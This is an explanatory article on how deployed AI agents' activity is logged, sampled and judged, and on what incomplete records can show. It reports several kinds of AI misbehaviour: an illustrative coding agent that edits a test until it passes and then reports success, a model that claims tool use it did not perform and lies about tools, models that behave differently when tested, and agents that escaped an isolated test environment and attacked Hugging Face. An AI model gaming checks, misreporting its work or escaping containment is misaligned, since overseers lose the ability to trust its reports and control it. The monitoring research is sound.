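# Logging coverage and sampling bias in records of deployed AI systems

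## How an AI agent's activity becomes a record

Companies that deploy language models keep records of what the models do, and most claims about how these systems behave in use rest on those records. When a company reports that its assistant seldom gives medical advice, or an auditor reports that a coding agent deleted nothing it should have left alone, somebody has searched the records and counted the relevant cases. The records are never complete. Some activity leaves no record, some records break off early or lack the part that mattered, and people and programs examine only a fraction of the rest. *Logging coverage* is the share of all activity that somebody recorded, kept or examined, depending on which of the three is being measured. *Sampling bias* is the error that arises when the examined part differs systematically from the rest.

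An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. The text of a chatbot conversation captures nearly everything that happens in it, but agents are harder to record because much of what matters happens outside the model's own text.

### One run of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a calendar export loses the time zone and fix it. The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the *harness*, opens files and runs programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as the layer that gives a model its tools, memory, permission limits and execution loop, which makes long tasks possible. In a test, the harness usually also scores the result.

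The harness first sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request, here to search the code for the export function's name. The harness runs the search and sends back the *tool output*, a list of matching files. The model takes the request, its own call and the list as input and produces the next call, and so on. Everything from the first instruction until the agent stops is one *run*. This run takes 39 steps (20 model calls and 19 tool calls), the last of which is a closing message to the developer.

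A *trace* is the stored record of a run. A *span* is the entry for one step in that run, with a name, a start and end time, a set of labelled fields and a pointer to the span above it. The usual format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common standards for *telemetry*, the data a running system sends out about its own activity. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives an example using the Copilot agent in the VS Code editor. One span covers the whole run, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it. The calendar run therefore yields 40 spans.

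What the spans contain depends on a setting. By default, according to the same walkthrough, they carry only metadata such as the model's name, durations and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Prompts, tool arguments and tool outputs appear only after somebody switches on content capture. For the calendar run the difference looks like this:

| Steps | What happens | Default record | Added by content capture |
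|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The model requests a search and the tool runs it | Model name, token counts, reason for stopping; tool name; durations | Instructions, request, search term, list of files |
| 3–14 | The agent opens six files | Same fields | File paths and contents |
| 15–16 | The agent runs the tests, and one fails | Same fields | Command and test report |
| 17–32 | The agent edits the export function four times, and the test fails after each edit | Same fields | New code and test reports |
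| 33–34 | The agent edits the test, which no longer checks the time zone | Same fields | New text of the test |
| 35–36 | The tests pass | Same fields | Test report |
| 37–38 | The agent lists its changes | Same fields | List of changes |
| 39 | The model reports that the bug is fixed | Model name, token counts, reason for stopping, duration | The message |

How one should judge this run depends on steps 33 and 34, but nothing in the default record sets them apart. The edit that makes the test ineffective appears as a span with a tool name and a duration, like the four edits to the function. The run ends normally, and anyone who has only the metadata sees a bug fix of ordinary length and cost.

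Content capture records the altered test but still leaves gaps. A span covers a tool call from the outside, so the processes that the test suite started, and any files or network addresses they touched, go unrecorded unless somebody instrumented them too. No span records whether the developer accepted the change or later discarded it. The standard's field for a tool's result applies when execution succeeded, so a tool that crashes or hangs may leave only an error class such as "timeout".

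*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), a test of how well language models trace a failure back to its source, uses a richer record format. Each event can include the earlier events it depended on, the actor and its role, the input and output, the tool's arguments and result, the origin of any retrieved document or memory, the status, any exception and the time. Few deployed systems are likely to store all of this for every step.

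### From activity to finding

Before an agent's work becomes part of a published number, somebody has to instrument the activity, capture its content, keep the record, draw a sample, and have a judge read the sample. Runs, or parts of runs, drop out at each of these five stages.

Instrumentation is the code that emits the spans. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, contrasts manual instrumentation with automatic or "zero-code" instrumentation, which operators attach to a program without changing its source. Automatic instrumentation suits quick rollouts and third-party software that the operator cannot edit, but it covers only the operations its makers provided for. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some agent frameworks come with instrumentation built in while others depend on outside tools. Application code often runs tools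 directly, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to manually instrument any tool call that automatic instrumentation misses. If nobody does this for a custom deployment script, the agent can run the script repeatedly without producing a span.

A well-instrumented program may still send no data, depending on its settings, so two teams in one company can use the same agent and leave very different records. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that Claude Code, its coding agent, exports metrics and events once an organization configures the export, with full traces as an option. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for its Codex agent includes a setting that turns analytics off for a single machine or profile.

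The next stage is content capture. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version of April 2026, sorts a span's fields by requirement level. A model-call span must have the type of operation and the provider. It should have token counts and the reason the model stopped, and the model's name where available. System instructions, input messages, output messages and tool definitions are all "Opt-In". On a tool span, the tool's name is recommended, while the arguments and result are opt-in. OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because the content is often sensitive, it is bulky and costs money to store, and regulation may restrict who can see it.

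OpenTelemetry's earlier *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn the capture off, but users now have to turn it on. The current text is not final. OpenTelemetry has moved its *Generative AI semantic conventions* to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. Existing instrumentation is supposed to keep emitting the version it already used unless a user opts in to the newest, so traces from two products may look similar but follow different rules.

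OpenTelemetry's defaults record that a tool call took place and how long it lasted. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* describes telemetry as capturing an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and external interactions, which it can do if the developer changes those defaults. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork says that exported events include the user's prompts and the inputs to tools, such as file paths and web addresses, but that export happens only after an administrator supplies an address to send them to. Until then, the organization has none of these events in its own systems.

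A record can still be lost before it reaches storage. A team that runs agents in production, writing for CNCF, recommends holding spans in memory and sending them in batches so that the agent never waits for the tracing system. The team acknowledges that when the trace store is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the telemetry is lost. The team also strips sensitive material from tool outputs before logging them, which is sensible but means that even a log that looks complete can differ from what the model received.

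Size limits do more damage than one might expect because each model call takes in the whole conversation so far. With content capture on, each model-call span therefore stores that history again. Suppose the calendar run opens with 5,000 tokens of instructions and request, and each of its twenty model calls, with its tool output, adds 2,000. The last call takes in 43,000 tokens, but the inputs of all twenty calls total 480,000, about eleven times as much. OpenTelemetry warns that such content may exceed what a storage system accepts for one field or message, and it lets instrumentation offer *truncation*, the cutting of text at a limit. Because the history is repeated, a tool output missing from its own span may still appear in the input of the next model call, unless it was truncated there too.

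When volume or privacy is a concern in production, OpenTelemetry recommends that the operator store the content separately and leave only a reference to it on the span. The code that uploads the content should run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A company can therefore hold the text of runs whose traces it discarded, and anyone who asks only about the traces will miss that text.

### Head sampling, tail sampling and the judge

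Sampled tracing goes back to Dapper, a system Google built for its own servers and described in 2010. Dapper recorded a small share of requests to keep overhead low. The practice is now routine. Cloudflare traces about 1% of requests to its Privacy Proxy, a network service that doesn't use AI, according to its *OpenTelemetry* page.

*Head sampling* decides whether to keep a run when the run starts. The sampler might keep one run in ten at random, and it passes each decision down to the later spans so that runs stay whole. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the fields that should be available for sampling decisions on a model call are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, none of which concerns the outcome. This helps anyone estimating how often a behaviour occurs, because a run that will go wrong has the same chance of selection as any other.

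That holds only while the choice is random. Samplers can also follow rules. The slides *There's a lot of bad telemetry out there* (2025) give an example from ordinary web services, where a sampler inside the application drops requests to monitoring addresses, which nobody misses, and keeps everything else. But every rule of this sort sets the *inclusion probability*, the chance that a given run is in the examined sample, to zero for some category of activity. A rule written to save money on routine agent jobs would exclude those jobs from the sample in the same way.

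*Tail sampling* decides whether to keep a run's trace after the run has ended, based on what happened in it. A typical rule keeps every run with an error and a few of the others. If 40 of 1,000 runs end in an error, and the rule keeps all 40 plus 5% of the other 960, the store holds 88 traces. About 45% of those traces have errors, compared with 4% of all runs. An analyst can correct for this by counting each of the 48 ordinary traces twenty times, but only if they know the rule.

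Tail sampling is the better tool for debugging, but it has two drawbacks for agents. The system must either hold all of a run's spans until the run ends or decide after a fixed time, which for a long run means deciding from its opening alone. The sampling rule also reliably keeps only the kinds of runs its author thought to look for. The calendar run ended without an error, so it is among the 960 and has a one-in-twenty chance of being kept.

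The *judge* comes last. It is the model or program that reads a trace and labels the behaviour in it. Some judges are simple automatic checks. The team writing for CNCF runs one on each completed trace, covering duration, cost, number of tool calls, loops and wasteful use of tokens, and people review only the sessions it flags. This works for runaway agents, but it would probably not flag the calendar run, which neither looped nor cost much.

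A language model as judge can read the content itself, but its accuracy can depend heavily on which model is used, even when the record is complete. Zhu and Pu gave five frontier models complete traces with a planted fault and asked which step had introduced it. The best model named the right step in 97.2% of cases and the worst in 33.8%. One generator produced all the faults, and they followed one pattern, a wrong reference that takes effect several steps later, so these figures are weak evidence of accuracy on real traces.

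### Coverage as a product

The share of runs that makes it through every stage is the product of the shares that pass each one. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 runs in a month, and instrumentation covers 98% of them. The company keeps 90% of the instrumented runs with their content and randomly samples 10% of those. The judge processes 95% of the sample without error. The rest fail because the trace is too long for the judge or because its reply can't be parsed by a program.

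0.98 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.084

About 8,400 runs, or 8.4%, have been through the whole process. The rates can be multiplied only if each is a share of the runs that survived the previous stage. "Without an error" here means only that the judge returned a label, not that the label is correct.

These are percentages of runs, and a percentage of spans would mean something different. If each span independently had a 98% chance of reaching the store, a run of 40 spans would arrive complete only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). The true figure would be higher, because real losses tend to come in clumps, such as when a store goes down for an hour. Still, a company that says it logs 98% of activity may be missing spans from a large share of its traces.

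The random draw removes nine traces in ten, by far the largest cut in the example, but it is also the least harmful. Suppose the judge finds some behaviour in 1% of the 8,400 runs. That percentage is the behaviour's *prevalence* among them, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2% from sampling error. Ten times as many runs would make the interval about a third as wide. Random sampling only reduces precision, whereas each of the other losses can also bias the estimate. If the 2,000 uninstrumented runs all came from one team with unusual tools, and the behaviour occurred in a fifth of them, the true prevalence would be close to 1.4%, and drawing more runs from the store would not reveal this.

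### Four different faults

The term "incomplete logs" covers several problems. For example, a company's claim that none of its agents weakened a test last month can fail in four ways, each of which needs a different fix.

The activity may not be on record, perhaps because the agent that weakened a test ran on a laptop where nobody had configured the export. Such a gap is hard to notice from the records alone. *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Anthropic suggests that administrators check for the metric that Claude Code emits at the start of each session, which will reveal an export that never worked. Counting the runs that left no record requires another source, such as the model provider's bill.

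The record may exist without anyone having examined it. The trace of the weakened test is stored, but the random sample didn't include it or the automatic check didn't flag it. This is the easiest fault to repair, because the company can go back and read more traces for as long as it keeps them.

Even a trace that someone has examined may be incomplete, because it held only metadata or because truncation had removed the text of the edit. Reading more traces of the same kind does not help. How much a gap matters depends on the question. When Zhu and Pu cut their traces down to metadata, models still detected nearly every failure but could almost never identify which step had caused it.

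The records may also come from the wrong setting. The company may have read every trace in full and found no weakened tests, but the traces came from a month of trial runs on practice repositories, and its claim was about live use. OpenTelemetry's advice makes this mistake easy. It describes recording content directly on the spans as best suited to environments where volume is manageable and privacy rules are no obstacle, such as pre-production. A team that follows this advice but never sets up the separate storage OpenTelemetry recommends for production will have its most readable traces from before any customer used the agent.

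## Four views of what records of AI activity can establish

Researchers disagree about which records can best support claims about how an AI system behaves in live use. Some want a representative sample of live traffic, while others think only controlled tests can reveal the failures that matter most. Outside investigators care more about who gets to check the records than about where they come from. Others argue for recording less, because traces are expensive to keep and contain a lot of private material. Few people hold only one of these views. For example, the OpenAI researchers who argue for live traffic also defend tests.

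### Representative samples of live traffic

The first argument for using live traffic is that failures are hard to imagine in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe three weaknesses in the tests that developers usually run before a release. The tests may be too narrow to cover the uses that bring out a new model's faults. Their prompts come from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", because people choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

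A random sample of real conversations addresses the first two weaknesses. If every conversation is equally likely to be selected, the sample contains ordinary and odd requests in the proportions in which users make them, and nobody has to predict what will go wrong. Coverage then becomes largely "a sample-size problem", as Williams and colleagues put it, though it also requires a judge sensitive enough to spot the misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that a developer can increase coverage by buying more computing time instead of paying people to write more tests.

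Their best example is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Developers would probably not have thought to write a test for this beforehand. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of realistic conversations would have revealed it before release. They acknowledge that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that such an audit would catch rarer unexpected behaviours.

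Live conversations also lack most of the cues that reveal a test, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort material into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and nearly all of the standard test material as tests. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but a developer who has only test results can't tell whether the behaviour changed. OpenAI asks how anyone could trust a released model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it.

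A rate estimated from representative traffic can also be tested against later events. In *deployment simulation*, which Williams and colleagues propose, a new model writes the next reply in real past conversations. The developer treats the share of bad replies as a forecast, then measures the rate in live use after release and compares the two. A score on deliberately hard prompts can serve as a forecast only after someone works out how it relates to ordinary use. For the same reason, some researchers have searched real coding sessions for misconduct instead of staging it.

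### Controlled tests

Live traffic is poorly suited to finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues say that traditional tests "remain crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks", meaning failures that are rare but severe. Their example is a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one (1 − e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.095), and the judge would still have to detect it. OpenAI puts the limit for its own experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. A tester who suspects a particular failure can instead construct the situation that would provoke it and repeat it as often as the budget allows.

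Past traffic also provides little evidence about abilities that past models did not have. A company about to let its agent make payments has no old traces that contain a payment. It could release the agent and watch, but then any harm it was trying to predict would fall on real customers. Williams and colleagues face a similar risk in their own method, because an unreleased agent replaying old work with access to live systems might leak information or damage something during the evaluation. They therefore have another model imitate the tools' responses.

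Testers also have the advantage of being able to know the right answer. Some coding tests set a task that no honest solution can complete, so any claim of success is suspect. A judge reading live traces lacks this advantage. In the calendar run described earlier, the agent edited a failing test until it passed. Even with the full text of that edit, the judge would still have to work out whether the original test was right about the time zone.

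The agent's reasons are even harder to recover. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that "a bad action on its own is not sufficient to conclude misalignment", because the model may have acted for benign reasons. According to the post, researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. It calls for *model forensics*, the investigation of an action after somebody has caught it. The calendar agent may have weakened the test to look successful, or because it judged the test out of date. Investigators cannot vary a stored trace, but they could run the task again with a note saying that the test is correct and see whether the agent still edits it.

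The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a post by a member of one of its teams, defines a model's propensity as "what models will try to do". It distinguishes two aims of research on propensities. One is close to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures. The other is to provide evidence on theoretical arguments about misalignment, which the post says requires modeling how an AI system makes decisions. A count of bad outcomes in live traffic would not by itself provide a model of how the system makes decisions.

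Anthropic (2026) also reports on its researchers' search for misbehaviour by agents "under controlled conditions", although its starting point includes an incident outside the lab. After a human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anthropic treats this as a warning sign, which seems fair. But one such incident shows only that the behaviour is possible, and finding its causes takes repeated trials that change one detail at a time.

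METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, wants investigators of serious incidents to have complete transcripts and to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. One question METR wants answered is whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which investigators cannot determine from a log of what it did.

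In principle, a tester can also record everything, because the tester controls the environment. I would not rely too heavily on this advantage, but the argument for tests does not depend on it.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026) found that most transcripts from the test were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none included the times of individual actions.

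### Checks by people outside the developer

A developer that publishes a rate of misbehaviour has usually chosen the traffic, the judge and the figures to release. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates and comparisons, which protects users but leaves readers unable to check the underlying conversations. They acknowledge that the strongest evidence about live behaviour comes from private data "available only to AI developers". Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that governments and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate models under realistic conditions, and they turn to public collections of conversations for this. Outsiders can use such collections to make their own estimates, but not to find out what is missing from a developer's records.

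The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can add. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board where the attack developed. The first search would tend to miss agents that used the board but attacked nobody. METR says the investigators significantly expanded and revised their report because of the additional data and experiments from their return visits.

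They also tested how complete their material was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Someone who reads a published rate has neither record and so cannot run this check.

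OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The period excluded agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless call the exercise "an excellent precedent", and they say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

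Others want access that does not depend on the company's agreement. In a letter of 9 September 2026, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes two critics, Arnold and Llerena, who compare AI incidents with plane crashes and train derailments. Government investigators of such accidents have "legal authority to compel evidence" and "preserve records". The power to preserve records could matter a great deal for AI, because a company may delete its traces before outsiders know to ask for them.

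METR set out its own proposal for outside investigations on 28 July 2026. Its investigators had part of the access it proposes. They read unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

An outside check can also go wrong. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR reports that these agents made errors the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure.

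METR's proposal concerns serious incidents, and extending it to say that no published rate means much until an outsider has checked it seems too strong. If a developer forecasts a rate before release and then measures something close to it, readers have learned something even without an audit. But Williams and colleagues deliberately use the same measuring procedure before and after release. If the judge misses a certain kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the two figures can agree while both are too low. An outsider with a different judge, or with a second record of the same activity, might find that error.

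An auditor of AI agents in ordinary businesses may not find a complete record anywhere. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. The data about these agents' work is "distributed across actors who don't share it". The paper covers monitoring by the businesses themselves and doesn't call for outside audits, but an auditor given access by the bank would face the same gaps as the bank.

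### Reasons to record less

Srikumar and Nguyen also doubt that the bank should try to log everything. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractical. People would also have to review whatever the monitoring flagged. Telling a defensible judgement about a client from a discriminatory one takes time and knowledge of banking. If the bank has too few reviewers with that knowledge, more logging will mostly add to the backlog of reviews.

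They recommend recording at a useful level of detail and monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They say engineering budgets currently drive these choices more than risk does. As a precedent, they cite cybersecurity, where network operators learned to log a sample of traffic, such as one packet in every thousand.

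Privacy would be a reason to limit logging even if storage were free. The bank's traces would contain identity documents and credit histories of people who may never have interacted with the model. A coding agent's traces can contain a company's source code and passwords. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy protections "designed into the schema from the start, not added later", with rules on what companies log, who may read it and how long they keep it.

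Each additional copy of a trace can be stolen, including one held by an auditor. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Even so, an organisation that asks for companies' complete transcripts has to be able to protect them.

Privacy protections also limit what a sample can represent. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and traffic from software that calls the models directly. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. They say their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". A privacy advocate could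 reasonably see most of these exclusions as the rules working properly, but a low rate in the sample still does not establish a low rate among excluded groups such as business customers.

One could go further and rely on restricting what agents can do, so they need less monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that sandboxes (closed environments for running an agent) and limits on its capabilities matter, but reply that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures". This is close to the argument for sampling live traffic, and it explains why even people who want fewer logs still want some.

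### Where the views are compatible

A developer can use live traffic to estimate how often common failures occur and controlled tests to look for rare, severe ones. OpenAI calls its simulation method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing. Testers can also find out what triggers a failure discovered in an audit of live traffic, such as calculator hacking, and developers can have the judge of live traffic check for failures first found in tests.

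Outsiders can check records without circulating private material widely. Wijk and colleagues read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and the public saw only their report. This arrangement reduces the privacy problem but leaves the developer in control of access, which Blumenthal and the other critics object to.

Sampling can also serve economy and privacy, since a company can estimate the rate of a common behaviour from a small random share of its runs. Monitoring by risk is harder to reconcile with a representative sample. Suppose a bank examines half of its 10,000 loan runs and 1% of its 90,000 meeting-note runs. It finds a certain fault in 100 of the 5,000 loan runs and 2 of the 900 meeting-note runs. The raw rate is 102 in 5,900, or 1.7%. The same correction as for tail sampling, with weights of 2 for loan runs and 100 for meeting-note runs, gives an estimate of 400 faulty runs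 in 100,000, or 0.4%.

The correction works, but the estimate is imprecise because half of it now depends on two meeting-note runs. If the bank had examined no meeting-note runs, it could not have made the correction. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare dangers, in which developers oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling.

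### The points in dispute

The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts, and people who accept all of the compromises above can still differ on them.

1. How much activity goes unrecorded or unexamined? A developer that publishes a rate from live traffic has to assume that the missing part could not change it much. Outside investigators want somebody to measure that part.

2. Do the surviving records differ from the lost ones? If the conversations that privacy rules exclude resemble the rest, leaving them out costs only precision. If business customers use agents for riskier work, the published rate could be wrong for them however large the sample.

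3. Does an incomplete trace change the verdict on a run? Logging fewer steps is an easy saving if a judge would reach the same verdict anyway. For the calendar run, it would depend on whether the log kept the text of one edit.

4. Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in live use? Supporters of live sampling doubt it, because test prompts are unusual and models often recognise them. Many testers are asking what a model can be brought to do, which is a different question from how often it does it.

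5. What does it mean when a sample contains no failures? It can be good evidence that a failure is uncommon and almost no evidence about a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations.

6. Is fuller recording worth its cost to budgets and privacy? Investigators of an incident will nearly always wish that the company had kept more. The company has to decide beforehand, for all the runs in which nothing goes wrong as well.

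## How much activity goes unrecorded or unexamined

A company can count the traces in its store and work out how many of them a judge has read. Finding runs that left no trace requires working out where runs could have been lost and comparing the store with a second source. Published figures for the share of OpenAI's internal agent activity outside monitoring range from under 0.1% to as much as 25%, depending on the period and on what counts as activity.

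### Activity that leaves no usable record

Agents that people run from their own scripts are one source of missing records. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the internal coding-agent traffic its monitoring did not cover came mainly from "bespoke or local setups". In the calendar example, the developer might have put the agent into a home-made script so that it could work overnight. The script calls the same model but isn't set up to export traces, so the company's trace store receives nothing, although the model's provider still receives and bills for every call.

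When a company runs an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own machines, no outside provider has a copy of the logs. The model's developer may know how often people have downloaded it, but one download can serve a single experiment or a million runs. The company may keep excellent logs, but nobody can add up the logs of every company that does this.

The number of agents is also easy to get wrong. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agents can also start *sub-agents* to do part of their work. OpenAI includes these when it counts its researchers' simultaneous sessions, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. A company that counts only the agents people launch will understate its activity. The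 main agent's trace may also omit everything about a sub-agent's work except the task it received and the summary it sent back. Similarly, if an agent starts a long background job and then stops, its trace ends while the job is still running.

A command can do much more than its output shows. An installer may replace forty files and restart a service, but the trace records only the word "done". Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on, or change, things outside the conversation. To rerun old coding tasks realistically, they wanted the code as it was at the time, including files that the developer had not yet added to version control. They had the full state of the code for only a subset of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, so they drew their sample from that subset. For the rest, they had the conversations but not enough information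 about the code to reconstruct what the agents had been working on.

When several agents work together, their messages may pass through a file, a database or a web page that no trace covers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could estimate how much was missing from their transcripts only because they also had the agents' message board.

A developer may record its models' reasoning but show it to nobody else. Williams and colleagues gave their judge the full reasoning when looking for misaligned actions, but outside researchers can't get this text for OpenAI's models. Outsiders sometimes get access by agreement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave important steps out of their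 written reasoning, so even the raw text may be incomplete.

The same METR report covers agents that companies use internally, which the public otherwise hears little about. The four companies told METR how they used and monitored these agents, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. They could also withdraw without anyone announcing it, so a company with an embarrassing gap in its records could have left before METR published anything. METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

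Internal use is substantial. The Free Press Journal reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using the equivalent of 3.1 agent-workdays for every day a human researcher worked. Training adds more runs that customers don't see. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. When the tasks involve tools, each attempt is an agent run. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring across training and testing after the Hugging Face attack exposed gaps in its safeguards.

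Some effects of an agent's run appear only after it ends, and in someone else's systems. A customer who misses a meeting because of the calendar agent's faulty export has no reason to connect it to a coding session three weeks earlier. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not consider any of these interactions a breach. OpenAI's traces might contain the requests its agents sent, but the agencies would have to check their own servers to find out what those requests did.

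### What OpenAI's deployment study left out

A company can also keep records but leave them out of a study. Williams and colleagues list their exclusions, so readers can work out fairly exactly what their rates cover.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, Codex, software that calls the models directly, Enterprise customers, OpenAI's own employees and people who had not allowed use of their data.

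In one result, the judge found GPT-5.4 Thinking lying about its use of tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 480. This rate is per reply, not per conversation, and covers only replies to consenting ChatGPT users outside the excluded groups, in conversations without attachments, between 7 and 21 days after the model's release. If every reply carried the same independent risk, about 4% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one such lie. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that lies once in a conversation may be more likely to lie again, which would concentrate the lies in fewer conversations.

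The rate also excludes coding agents, which Williams and colleagues studied separately using roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own employees. Neither part of the study covers coding agents run by outside customers, or products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, in which a model might answer insurance claims or update a customer database.

Studies of ChatGPT conversations omit a growing amount of activity. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside the original audience of software developers. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use there. A study of ChatGPT conversations alone would now miss most of what OpenAI's staff do with its models, even if it included employees.

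Most of these exclusions are of activity that was recorded but not examined. OpenAI evidently has usage data for Codex, because Johnston and colleagues used an automated, privacy-protecting pipeline to analyse use by personal accounts, organisations and employees. The company could therefore report the volume of excluded traffic without anyone judging its content. A reader who knows only that the study covered 1.3 million conversations can't tell what share of OpenAI's traffic that was.

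### Why coverage needs an independent count

Coverage is a fraction, and the usual mistake is to take its numerator and denominator from the same system. If a laptop never exports its traces, its runs are missing from both. The trace store might then show 50,000 runs started and 50,000 completed, and a manager might reasonably conclude that nothing is missing.

The figure for total activity has to come from a source that keeps counting when tracing fails. For a company that buys access to a model, the provider's bill is a good choice. A *gateway*, a server that routes all of a company's model calls, can also count them, but it is a poor check on traces it writes itself. Network logs can show connections to a model provider from machines that nobody knew were running agents.

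OpenAI already has a count of this kind for its researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values their use of agents at the prices outside customers would pay. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day, and one at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These totals do not depend on whether anyone monitored the runs. They give long, expensive runs more weight than short ones, so a share of spending may differ a good deal from a share of runs.

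Websites can count the agents that visit them. HUMAN Security, a security vendor, publishes monthly figures for the agent traffic it observes. In August 2026, the Comet browser accounted for 40.7% of that traffic and Codex, appearing for the first time, for 7.3%. Such figures can reveal activity that an agent's operator failed to log, but they do not include agents that only edit files on a laptop or agents that the vendor does not recognise.

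Here is how a company might reconcile its provider's bill with its trace store for one month. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Calls on the provider's bill | 2,400,000 |
| Subtract automatic retries, which share a span with the original call | −60,000 |
| Subtract calls from test runs, which have their own store | −90,000 |
| **Calls that should have a span** | **2,250,000** |
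| Model-call spans in the trace store | 2,020,000 |
| Subtract duplicates, which the exporter sent twice after a timeout | −40,000 |
| **Calls that do have a span** | **1,980,000** |
| **Missing calls** | **270,000** |

The store has 88% of the calls it should have. The adjustments matter because errors on the two sides can cancel out. If the exporter had sent 270,000 duplicates instead of 40,000, the store would have held 2,250,000 spans, exactly the number expected, and a check that didn't remove duplicates would have shown no missing calls.

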